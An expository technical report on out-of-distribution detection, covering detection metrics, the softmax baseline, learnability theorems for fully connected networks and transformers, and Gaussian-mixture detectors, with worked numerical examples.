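# Guarantees for out-of-distribution detection in neural decoders

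## What a detection guarantee promises, and what a neural decoder is

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model receives data unlike its training data. A neural network learns from a finite set of examples, and engineers then use it on inputs that nobody chose in advance. Most networks produce an answer for any input of the right format, and the answer can look just as confident when the input is completely unlike the training data. A detector is a separate rule that flags such inputs so that a person or another program can step in. Most research on detectors reports their performance on test data. A smaller body of work provides guarantees, which are proofs that a detector will behave in a certain way on untested data, or that no detector can.

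*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem of out-of-distribution inputs with the example of a language model that is trained to summarise news and then given a recipe. It also cites a real case, reported by Ren and colleagues in 2023, in which a summariser trained on BBC articles commonly responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". The change was slight by human standards, since both outlets publish news in English. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes even the largest current models as limited by their training data and prone to confident errors on rare or unfamiliar inputs.

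### The vocabulary of detection

In-distribution (ID) data comes from the same probability distribution as the training data. For this summariser, that means roughly articles like those the BBC publishes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from some other distribution, usually one that the detector's builders can't specify in advance. The detector scores each item and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. Papers differ on whether high or low scores are suspicious. In the table below, high scores are suspicious, and the scores are made up.

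| Item | Source | Score | Flagged above 0.65? | Flagged above 0.35? | Flagged above 0.22? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election report | ID | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| Court report | ID | 0.15 | no | no | no |
| Football result | ID | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| Obituary | ID | 0.30 | no | no | yes |
| Bank's quarterly results | ID | 0.60 | no | yes | yes |
| Another publisher's article | OOD | 0.25 | no | no | yes |
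| Forum post | OOD | 0.40 | no | yes | yes |
| Chat transcript | OOD | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| Recipe | OOD | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID items that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD items that it flags. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector raises no false alarms, but its detection rate is only 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the false-alarm rate to 20% and the detection rate to 75%. At 0.22, the detector flags every OOD item but also two of the five genuine articles.

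AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD item gets a higher suspicion score than a random ID item. The OOD item scores higher in 17 of the table's 20 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with the 0.5 expected from random scores.

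Benchmark tables often also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, which is easy to misread because papers differ on which items count as positives. Hofmann and colleagues count ID items as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD items the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of ID items, which is the miss rate at 5% false alarms. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) counts OOD items as positives, and under that convention FPR95 is the share of ID items the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD items.

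The term "out-of-distribution" is somewhat loose. Hofmann and colleagues formally define an item as OOD when its probability under the ID distribution falls below a small number ε. By that rule, a genuine but very odd BBC article is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat the search for odd items as a separate task, anomaly detection, because a rare item does not show that the distribution has changed.

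Someone who knew both distributions could write down the best detector at once. Its score is the likelihood ratio

p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x),

where the numerator is the probability density of item x under the OOD distribution and the denominator its density under the ID distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 that Paplhám and colleagues apply to this problem, establishes that no other score has a higher detection rate at any given false-alarm rate. The trouble is the numerator. The best score for catching recipes is different from the best score for catching CNN articles, and the person who builds the detector generally does not know which will turn up.

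### Softmax confidence, the historical baseline

The usual point of comparison for detectors dates from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They worked mainly with classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of K labels. The last layer of a classifier produces K numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

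p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The baseline takes the largest of these probabilities as the score and flags the input when the score is low. It needs no extra training and no OOD examples.

The top probability is a poor measure of how confident one should be. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The AUROC for the same noise was still 0.90, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The AUROC depended heavily on the OOD data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal had an AUROC of 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. For a speech recogniser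 and recordings with background babble, the AUROC rounded to 1.00.

Nine years later, Li and colleagues found that the baseline was still competitive with its many successors. They tested 14 image classifiers with ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, as the ID data. At a threshold that let 95% of ID images pass, softmax confidence and similar scores missed over 60% of OOD images on average. The result was worse for BART, a language model that they used to classify the logical relation between two sentences. BART classified 96% of ID pairs correctly, yet at the same kind of threshold these scores missed more than 95% of the items from one OOD dataset, about as many as random flagging would miss.

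They explain that softmax probabilities measure doubt about which label fits, and an input can be out of distribution without raising that doubt. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. Conversely, an ordinary ImageNet photograph of several objects can get a low top probability because several labels apply. *CORE* (2026) gives a related reason in terms of linear algebra. The logits are Wz, where z is the vector of features in the network's last hidden layer and W is a weight matrix, so any part of z that W sends to zero does not affect the score.

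Li and colleagues go further and argue that no score built on such a classifier can fix this. To estimate the best achievable result, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, which a real detector would not have. Even with the largest image model they tried, its AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on the hardest dataset. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. Still, existing detectors did much worse than even this linear classifier.

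Benchmarks are still useful, but a benchmark figure is an average over a chosen OOD collection and can change greatly with that choice. Hofmann and colleagues tested an older detector on a BBC-trained summariser. The detector averages the network's internal vectors for an article and measures how far the average lies from its usual position. Its AUROC was above 0.99 against chat dialogues but 0.69 against CNN and Daily Mail articles, 92% of which it missed at a 5% false alarm rate. An engineer who had tested only on chats would have seen excellent results but had almost no protection against CNN and Daily Mail articles. A high AUROC is not a guarantee, because it doesn't specify in advance the conditions under which it holds.

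### What counts as a neural decoder

A neural decoder, in the broad sense, is a neural network that turns a code, an internal representation or a context into an output. Language models are decoders in this sense because they turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Image generators turn a compressed code or a vector of random numbers into a picture. Activation oracles (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025) are language models that take in another model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, and answer questions about them in words. Other decoders recover the bits of a message from a noisy radio signal, or an intended movement or sentence from brain recordings.

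The word "decoder" on its own can also mean one half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an input and the other restores it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a pair in which one network describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Strictly, only the second network is the decoder. The broad sense includes both, which suits this report because people read the first network's descriptions and any mistakes in them.

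In coding theory, "neural decoder" means, more narrowly, a neural network that corrects transmission errors. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026) uses the phrase as an ordinary index term, and *Interplay Between Belief Propagation and Transformer* (2025) compares neural decoders with classical algorithms for the same task. *FM-Receiver* (2026) describes such a decoder as taking in log-likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly the received signal favours a 0 over a 1, and producing an estimate of the transmitted codeword. In neuroscience, "neural" refers to nerve cells, and a neural decoder is any algorithm, network or not, that infers a movement, a stimulus or an intention from the cells' activity.

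Softmax confidence does not transfer easily to most of these systems because it assumes the model picks one label from a fixed list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation* (2025) gives the example of DeepRx, a neural radio receiver with thousands of output bits per sample, for which class-by-class detectors make no sense. A language model has a softmax for every token, so the obvious adaptation is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words of its own summary. When Hofmann and colleagues tried this on the summariser, the AUROC against CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.42. This is worse than chance, because summaries of those articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC's own.

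Decoders show the difference between flagging an unfamiliar input and flagging an unacceptable output, which is easy to miss with classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on activations from a base model, then applied it to fine-tuned versions that hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. All of these inputs were out-of-distribution. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged every input and rejected the right answers along with the wrong ones. Conversely, the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained sometimes contained invented details even for unremarkable text, such as a particular king when the passage mentioned only his dynasty. Asking the model how reliable its answers are does not solve the problem. *Confidence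 and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes from earlier studies that the confidence a language model writes down is usually too high unless it has been trained for the purpose.

Researchers have measured how far the two aims diverge, but only for classifiers and age estimators. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they detected OOD inputs, and again by how well they detected inputs on which the network made avoidable errors. On a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for OOD images similar to the ID ones and 0.04 for very different ones. On photographs of faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47 respectively.

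### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

We can compare guarantees by which items they cover, which of the two errors they bound, what they assume about the data, and which networks they apply to.

Coverage can mean an average or a worst case. "The detector flags 90% of recipes" describes an average over some distribution of recipes, so it can be true even if the detector misses every recipe that opens with a personal story. A certificate is a computed bound that provably holds for every item in a stated set, including any that an adversary chooses. What it guarantees therefore depends on how large the set is and whether its items are inputs or outputs.

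False alarms are much easier to bound than missed detections. An engineer can score a few thousand fresh ID articles, set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it, and expect about 5% false alarms on later ID articles, without knowing anything about recipes. But flagging 5% of items at random would give the same false-alarm rate. The main difficulty is that a useful bound on the detection rate requires some knowledge of the OOD data. AUROC doesn't bound either rate at a particular threshold. In the made-up scores, the AUROC is 0.85, yet half the OOD items are missed at the threshold that gives no false alarms.

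The false-alarm and detection rates don't account for how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector flags 50% of OOD inputs and 5% of all others, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. It will flag 50 of the OOD inputs and 495 of the others, so about nine in ten flags will be false.

A guarantee is most often narrower than it sounds because of its assumptions about the data. A proof may require that ID and OOD items never overlap, that the OOD distribution belongs to a known family, or that the builder has some OOD examples. The first assumption is hard to check for unseen data. Some assumption is unavoidable, however. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection is not learnable from ID data alone if the possible distributions are unrestricted, and concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Detection is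 "learnable" here if a single algorithm's error approaches the best possible as the training sample grows, for every distribution in a stated family.

A result is architecture-specific when its proof depends on a particular kind of network. For example, Fang and colleagues prove a theorem about fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. If ID and OOD data do not overlap, detection with these networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The theorem is about the functions that fully connected networks can compute, so the same result for transformers, the design behind current language models, would need a separate proof. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to any architecture because it concerns only the scores, however they are produced.

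Measured performance can also depend on architecture. In the benchmarks of *CORE*, scores built on logits performed most consistently across architectures, while scores built on internal features showed the widest gap between transformers and convolutional networks, an older design for images. A feature-based score that works well on one therefore needs to be tested again on the other.

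## When detection can be learned from in-distribution data alone

The likelihood ratio is the best score when both distributions are known. Someone building a detector usually knows neither and has only a sample of ID data, such as a few thousand BBC articles. The question for learning theory is whether some algorithm can turn that sample into a nearly optimal detector, and how large the sample must be. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out a general theory of this problem, which Fang and colleagues extended to AUROC in 2024.

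### The formal setting

In this theory, a domain consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a proportion α of OOD items at test time. A domain space is a set of domains that represents the builder's assumptions. For example, a builder who assumes only that ID and OOD data never overlap is working with the space of all non-overlapping domains. A hypothesis space is the set of detectors from which the algorithm can choose, such as all those that a network of a certain size can compute. The algorithm may use its knowledge of both spaces, but its only information about which domain it faces is the ID sample.

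The detectors of Fang and colleagues also sort ID items into classes. The main ideas already appear with a single ID class, where the risk of a detector is the share of test items that it gets wrong:

risk = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate.

Detection is learnable under risk if there is an algorithm, and a sequence of numbers ε(n) that shrinks to zero, such that for every domain in the space

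(average risk of the algorithm's detector) − (lowest risk in the hypothesis space) ≤ ε(n),

where n is the number of ID items in the sample and the average runs over possible samples. The algorithm only has to come close to the best available detector, which may itself be poor. But the same ε(n) must work for every domain, and α can be anything from 0 up to (but not including) 1.

Under AUC (the same quantity as AUROC), learnability requires the algorithm to output a score instead of a yes-or-no detector, and the score's AUROC must approach the best that any score in a given set achieves. The proportion α has no effect, because AUROC compares one ID item with one OOD item regardless of how common each kind is.

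Ordinary supervised learning has guarantees that hold for every distribution, provided the hypothesis space is not too rich. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the detectors in the space can split into accepted and flagged items in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for supervised learning, but it is not enough for OOD detection.

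### Why overlap rules out learning

Suppose ID data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2 and OOD data are uniform on the interval from 1 to 3. Any sensible detector accepts items below 1 and flags items above 2. Half the ID items and half the OOD items lie between 1 and 2, and the best decision there depends on α, the proportion of items that are OOD. If α is below 0.5, accepting everything in the overlap gives the lowest risk, α/2. If α is above 0.5, flagging everything there gives the lowest risk, (1 − α)/2. An ID sample contains no information about α, so more ID data will not help an algorithm choose. If it accepts the overlap and α is 0.9, its risk is 0.45, whereas flagging the overlap would have given 0.05.

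Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test, which they call the linear condition. The detector that the algorithm produces does not depend on α, so its average risk plotted against α is a straight line. The lowest possible risk in the example rises from 0 to 0.25 at α = 0.5 and then falls back towards 0, and no straight line stays close to a tent. The linear condition requires the lowest possible risk to be a straight line too:

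lowest risk at α = (1 − α) × (lowest false-alarm rate) + α × (lowest miss rate).

They prove that detection is not learnable under risk unless this condition holds. The condition fails whenever ID and OOD data overlap and the hypothesis space allows both a false-alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of zero, even if by different detectors. A detector that accepts every input and one that flags every input are enough to provide these two rates. Detection is therefore not learnable over the space of all domains unless every detector in the hypothesis space flags the same inputs. For fully connected networks with one ID class, detection is not learnable if the domain space contains even one domain where ID and OOD data overlap.

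The problem also applies to AUROC, even though α doesn't affect it. Suppose the ID data consist of two items, *a* and *b*, in equal numbers, and the OOD data are either always *a* or always *b*. A score that ranks *a* as more suspicious than *b* has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The ID data are the same in both cases, so the best AUROC an algorithm can guarantee from them alone is 0.5, which it achieves by giving both items the same score. Fang and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for the scores that fully connected networks can compute.

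The impossibility under risk depends heavily on α, the share of inputs that will be OOD, being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that some spaces with overlapping domains become learnable when α is fixed and the algorithm knows it. This is a real reason for optimism, but few builders could say what α will be for future inputs.

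### Two worlds that look alike

Detection is still not learnable in general even if we assume that the two supports, the regions where the distributions put their probability, do not overlap. Fang and colleagues call the space of all such domains the separate space. An example with two worlds shows why detection is not always learnable there.

In world A, ID data are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD data lie on [2, 3]. In world B, ID data are uniform over a fixed set of a billion points chosen at random from [0, 1], and OOD data fill the rest of [0, 1] except for an interval one trillionth wide around each point. These intervals cover at most a thousandth of [0, 1], so OOD data can appear almost anywhere in it. The supports are disjoint in both worlds, so a perfect detector exists in each.

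In a sample of 1,000 ID items, only a repeated value could reveal that the sample came from world B. The sample contains 499,500 pairs, and each pair matches with probability one in a billion, so the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000. Without a repeat, the sample has the same distribution as 1,000 uniform draws, because the billion points were drawn uniformly. Yet the right detector accepts all of [0, 1] in world A and flags at least 99.9% of it in world B.

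No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose that, after seeing 1,000 different values, an algorithm accepts a fraction q of [0, 1]. Its false-alarm rate in world A is 1 − q and its miss rate in world B is almost q, so the two rates add up to about 1 for any q. An algorithm with few false alarms in world A therefore misses nearly all OOD items in world B. With q = ½, an algorithm raises false alarms on half of the ID items in world A and misses about half of the OOD items in world B.

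### Fully connected networks and finite inputs

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable under risk in the separate space if the hypothesis space has finite VC dimension, at least one detector flags each input, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Fully connected networks of fixed size with rectified activations (which replace negative values with zero) meet all three conditions when the inputs form a continuum. This gives the "only if" direction of their result that these networks can learn detection in the separate space if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The same holds for detectors that threshold a softmax score computed by such a network.

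The positive half is less useful than it looks. Every digital input comes from a finite set, so the condition always holds on a computer. But that set can be huge. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the format of the standard handwritten-digit collection, can take about 10^1888 values. With finitely many inputs, an algorithm can use a lookup table to accept exactly the items it has already received and flag everything else. It never misses an OOD item, and its false alarms disappear once the sample contains nearly all the ID items that ever occur.

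The theorems also require a highly expressive network. For one ID class and finitely many inputs, Fang and colleagues show that the hypothesis space must contain every possible detector except the one that flags everything. Its VC dension must therefore be at least the number of possible inputs minus one. Under AUC, learning is impossible for a fixed network once there are (28d + 14) × log(14d + 7) possible inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the pairwise comparisons that the scores can make. For d = 10, that is about 1,470 inputs, using natural logarithms. A finite input set therefore makes detection learnable only with a network large enough for that set, and no such network could be built for images or text.

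### Assumptions that make learning possible

Fang and colleagues then look for smaller domain spaces in which learning does work. Their compatibility condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every OOD distribution paired with it in the space. If the inputs are bounded and the space contains only finitely many ID distributions, detection is learnable under risk if and only if this condition holds. The excess risk can then fall almost as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it.

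The two worlds show why it matters that the theorem assumes finitely many ID distributions. Suppose the builder knows that the data come either from world A or from one particular world B, whose billion points are on file. A single sample is then enough to tell which, because a draw from world A has no chance of landing exactly on a listed point. The example was hard only because the points could be anywhere. Fang and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets. However, a dataset is a sample, and infinitely many distributions could have produced it. The theorem requires a finite list of candidate distributions, fixed in advance, and nobody has such a list for news articles.

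A different assumption limits how unevenly the data can be spread. It requires an equal mixture of the ID and OOD distributions to have a density between 1/b and b, for some fixed number b, relative to a reference measure such as length or volume. World B violates this assumption because half of its mixture lies on points with no length. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if the reference measure has a finite total and the hypothesis space is not too rich and contains a perfect detector for every domain. For fully connected networks with one ID class (and a mild technical condition), containing such detectors is also necessary. Fang and colleagues note that this equivalence also holds for convolutional networks. Transformers have a separate learnability theorem.

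### Letting the algorithm decide when to stop

The definition of learnability used so far requires a single ε(n) to hold for every domain, so the sample size needed for a given error cannot depend on the domain. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and compare it with non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm draws ID items until it chooses to stop, and the number it needs can depend on the distribution. It must stop with probability 1, and its detector must then be within a chosen error of the best one, with a chosen level of confidence.

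Even with this large relaxation, the separate space remains unlearnable. In world A, the algorithm must eventually stop and accept most of [0, 1]. Suppose it nearly always stops within a million items. In a version of world B with 10^18 points instead of a billion, it will then almost certainly see no repeats, stop at the same stage and accept nearly all the OOD data.

Garov and Chaudhuri's own proof is subtler. They start with ID data uniform on [0, 1], remove one tiny interval, and place all the OOD data at a single point inside it. An algorithm whose sample contains nothing from that interval can't distinguish a real gap from chance. If it tends to accept points in unsampled intervals, it misses the OOD point, but if it tends to flag them, it raises false alarms throughout [0, 1] when there is no gap. They conclude that, for any algorithm, some domain in the separate space gives an expected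 risk of at least α(1 − α). When 10% of items are OOD (α = 0.1), the bound is 0.09, close to the 0.10 risk of a detector that never flags anything.

The same construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. As Garov and Chaudhuri quote it, the conjecture is that detection is learnable if the hypothesis space is learnable in ordinary supervised learning and contains, for every domain, one detector that is nearly the best on both kinds of error. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept all of [0, 1] except for one point. This hypothesis space has a VC dimension of only 1, yet no algorithm can learn which point to exclude. The quoted condition applies to each domain separately, so it is weaker than the compatibility condition. But if each gap were centred on its OOD point, every ID distribution would be paired with a single OOD distribution, so the compatibility condition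 would also hold and the same argument would still apply.

### A learner that never misses

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a sound algorithm for cases where learning is possible, which they call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It considers every domain in the space whose ID support contains the sample, and it accepts an input only if none of those domains has OOD data there. Its miss rate is zero by construction for any sample size, as long as the true domain is in the space. The false-alarm rate, usually the easy error to bound, is uncertain here, and the procedure succeeds only if that rate shrinks as the sample grows.

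Whether it does depends on the assumptions. In their results below, "bounded" means that the ID support has a diameter below a number known in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable if the algorithm chooses the sample size? | Learnable with one sample size for all domains? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Yes if bounded |
| Disjoint supports, smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes if bounded |
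| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | No in two or more dimensions | No in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID density exists | Yes | No in two or more dimensions, even if bounded |

If the ID and OOD supports are more than a known distance τ apart, any point within τ of a training item is safe to accept, so the algorithm accepts the union of balls of radius τ around the sample. This resembles a practical method that flags inputs far from their nearest training examples. Fang and colleagues had already noted that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds under this separation when the input space is closed and bounded. Without a bound on the ID support, no fixed sample size is always enough, because the ID data could be spread over any number of widely separated clusters. An algorithm that chooses its own sample size can first find a ball that contains most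 of the ID data and then cover the data in that ball.

The smoothness assumption is Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a density f can change by requiring |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. If the OOD density is smooth, it must be close to zero near any ID point, since it is zero at the point itself. With C = γ = 1, it is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.01. Small regions around the training items therefore contain very little OOD data. If the ID density is smooth instead, it must be low near OOD data, so the algorithm accepts only regions where training items are dense. World B satisfies neither version, because its ID data have no density and its OOD density jumps at the edge of every cleared interval. These two results are among the few positive ones for OOD data that come arbitrarily close to ID data. Fang and colleagues left open whether detection is feasible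 in that case.

A support is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The algorithm can then safely accept the convex hull of the sample, which is the smallest convex region that contains it. On a line, a single sample size works for all domains. In the plane, this method can fail, for example when 99% of the ID data are spread around the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so nearly all new items on the edge fall outside it and the false-alarm rate stays at 99% or more. If the ID data have a density, the edge carries no probability and the hull eventually covers almost everything. But the data can still be concentrated arbitrarily close to the edge, so no single sample size is enough for every domain.

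### The no-free-lunch theorem

Several of the negative entries in the right-hand column rest on one theorem, which Garov and Chaudhuri adapt from supervised learning. In their terms, a domain space shatters a set of inputs if every way of dividing the set into ID and OOD items occurs in some domain. The theorem shows that uniform learning is impossible if the space shatters arbitrarily large sets and its assumptions restrict only the supports, not how probability is distributed within them. A more general version covers spaces of smooth densities.

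The proof is short enough to follow with numbers. Suppose the algorithm uses 1,000 training items. Take 3,000 inputs that the space shatters, choose 2,000 of them at random to be the ID data, all equally likely, and make the other 1,000 the OOD data. The sample reveals at most 1,000 of the ID inputs. That leaves at least 1,000 ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs that the algorithm has never seen, with nothing to tell them apart. If it accepts all of these, it misses every OOD item and has a risk of α. If it flags them all, it raises false alarms on at least half of the ID data and has a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. Any mixture of the two does no better than the cheaper option, so the expected risk in the worst domain is at least

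min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

For α up to one third, this minimum is α, the risk of a detector that never flags anything. In the worst case, no amount of training data improves on this risk unless OOD items make up more than a third of the inputs. The argument does not depend on any property of images or numbers, and a similar difficulty arises for a language model that must recognise invalid text after training only on valid text.

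### What a separation distance buys, and what it costs

A known separation distance with bounded ID data escapes the theorem, because only so many inputs fit into a bounded region if they must lie more than τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the region into M small cubes of diameter τ. One training item in a cube is enough for the algorithm to accept the whole cube. They show that

N = (M/ε) × log(M/ε)

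training items bring the risk down to ε, except with a probability of at most ε.

The difficulty is that M grows rapidly with the dimension of the data. Suppose the ID data lie in a unit cube and τ = 0.1. In two dimensions, the small squares have sides of 0.1/√2, so it takes 15 to cover each edge, and M = 225. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 38,000 training items, which is reasonable for a news archive. In ten dimensions, each edge needs 32 cubes, so M is 32^10, or about 10^15, and the formula gives about 8 × 10^17 items.

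That figure is sufficient, but a better algorithm might need fewer training items. It would still need more than three billion to guarantee anything better than the minimum above, which follows from applying the no-free-lunch argument to a grid with a spacing just above 0.1. Such a grid has ten points along each edge, and so 10^10 points in ten dimensions, and the assumptions allow any division of them into ID and OOD.

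The internal vectors of a neural network often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, far more than ten. The number of training items needed may still be manageable, because only cubes containing ID data need one, and there are far fewer of these if the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. That would be an additional assumption about the data, and τ would still have to be known.

### Two readings of the theorems

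Since no detector works everywhere, Fang and colleagues recommend designing different algorithms for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the impossibility results but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, and because a benchmark is closer to an average case than to one where an adversary picks the domain after studying the algorithm.

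The readings are compatible, because an impossibility theorem establishes that some domain in the space defeats the algorithm, and nobody expects to encounter world B. But the hopeful reading provides no guarantee until somebody can state the convenient property and check it. The distance τ can't be checked in advance because it depends on where the unseen OOD data lie. Samples can't confirm that the ID density is smooth, since worlds A and B produce the same samples and only one of them is smooth. Convexity with a density needs no constant, but it gives no sample size that anyone could plan for.

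Garov and Chaudhuri propose an average-case theory as future work, but it would face the same question in another form. If worlds like B are one in a million, accepting all of [0, 1] is very likely to be correct, but that probability has to come from something other than the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest giving the detector a batch of unlabelled test items, as some statistical tests already do. This changes the problem because the batch may contain OOD data.

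### Assuming a Gaussian mixture

A builder can also assume a specific formula for the ID data. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the ID distribution to be a mixture of k Gaussian bell curves, one for each class, with different means but the same covariance, which describes their spread. Their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), is

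GEM(x) = log[exp(−d₁²/2) + … + exp(−d_k²/2)],

where d_j is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean of class j, that is, the distance measured in units of the spread in that direction. Low scores are suspicious. When the classes are equally common, GEM equals the logarithm of the ID density plus a constant, so a threshold on GEM flags exactly the same inputs as a threshold on the true density. A weighted version does the same for unequal classes.

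Their one-dimensional example has two classes with means at −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. Softmax confidence is 0.5, its lowest possible value, at x = 0, midway between the classes. It is practically 1 at x = 10, which is eight standard deviations from the nearer mean. Ranking inputs by softmax confidence therefore marks 0 as more likely to be out-of-distribution than 10, although the in-distribution density at 0 is about 20 trillion times as high. GEM correctly ranks 10 as the more likely out-of-distribution input.

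This guarantee differs in kind from learnability. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so it overlaps with any OOD distribution that has a density, and Fang and colleagues show that learning under risk can fail when there is such overlap. Morteza and Li avoid this conflict by comparing GEM with what they call the ideal detector, a threshold on the ID density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this detector is optimal if the likelihood ratio of OOD to ID density always falls as the ID density rises, as it does, for example, when the OOD density is constant over the inputs in question. GEM still matches the ideal detector when OOD data concentrate where ID data are also common, but both can then perform badly.

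For neural networks, Morteza and Li apply the same formula to the features in the last hidden layer, estimating the means and covariance from the training data. The lemma holds for any architecture whose features follow such a mixture. They tested a convolutional image classifier on six OOD collections, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the ID data, softmax confidence missed 80% of OOD images on average and GEM missed 57%. An older score that uses only the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean also missed 57%, although it does not match the density exactly. With the ten-class CIFAR-10 as the ID data, GEM missed 37%. The energy score, which sums the exponentials of the network's ordinary logits and has no such guarantee, missed 33%.

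## A learnability theorem for transformers

Fang and colleagues proved their theorem about finite inputs only for fully connected networks. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2024) prove a counterpart for transformers in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* and use it to motivate a training method called GROD (Generate Rounded OOD Data). As with fully connected networks, if ID and OOD data never overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

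### The networks and the assumptions

A transformer receives a sequence of τ tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers. For images, the tokens are patches. In the definition used by Zhou and colleagues, a small fully connected layer first resizes the vectors, and a stack of blocks then processes them. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer compares the tokens in pairs to compute weights, then uses them to give every position a weighted average of information from all positions. The feed-forward layer transforms each position separately.

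A final classifier turns the result into K + 1 scores, one for each of the K ID classes and one for the label "OOD". The detector either picks the label with the highest score or flags the input as OOD when a summary of the scores, such as softmax confidence, falls below a threshold. The hypothesis space contains every detector such a network can compute, for any number of blocks and any block size.

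Besides disjoint supports, the theorem assumes that the loss for flagging an ID item as OOD is at least as large as the loss for putting it in the wrong ID class. This requirement is mild, and it holds if every mistake has a loss of 1.

### How the proof works

Suppose first that there are infinitely many possible inputs. A transformer of any fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so the impossibility theorem of Fang and colleagues for non-overlapping data applies directly.

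For finitely many inputs, Zhou and colleagues follow the proof that Fang and colleagues gave for fully connected networks and replace one step:

1. Choose any labelling of the inputs. Because the inputs are isolated points, some continuous function takes the desired scores at all of them, for example 10 for the right label and 0 for the others.
2. A large enough transformer approximates this function as closely as necessary. If every score is within 4 of its target, the right label gets at least 6 and the others at most 4, so the network picks the right label.
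3. The transformers can therefore compute every possible labelling, including a perfect detector for every division of the inputs into ID and OOD.
4. Fang and colleagues had already shown that detection is learnable when the hypothesis space contains every labelling of a finite input set.

Only the second step is new. It places K + 1 smaller transformers side by side, one for each score. The argument needs only that large transformers can approximate any continuous function and that transformers of fixed size have a finite VC dimension, so attention hardly matters. Fully connected networks also have both properties, which is why the condition is the same.

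### How large the network must be

The theorem comes with two recipes for a sufficient network. One uses narrow blocks and a depth that grows in proportion to

τ × (1/δ)^(dτ),

where δ is the spacing of a grid laid over the inputs. With d = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is 100 for a single token and 10^21 for ten tokens, up to a constant factor.

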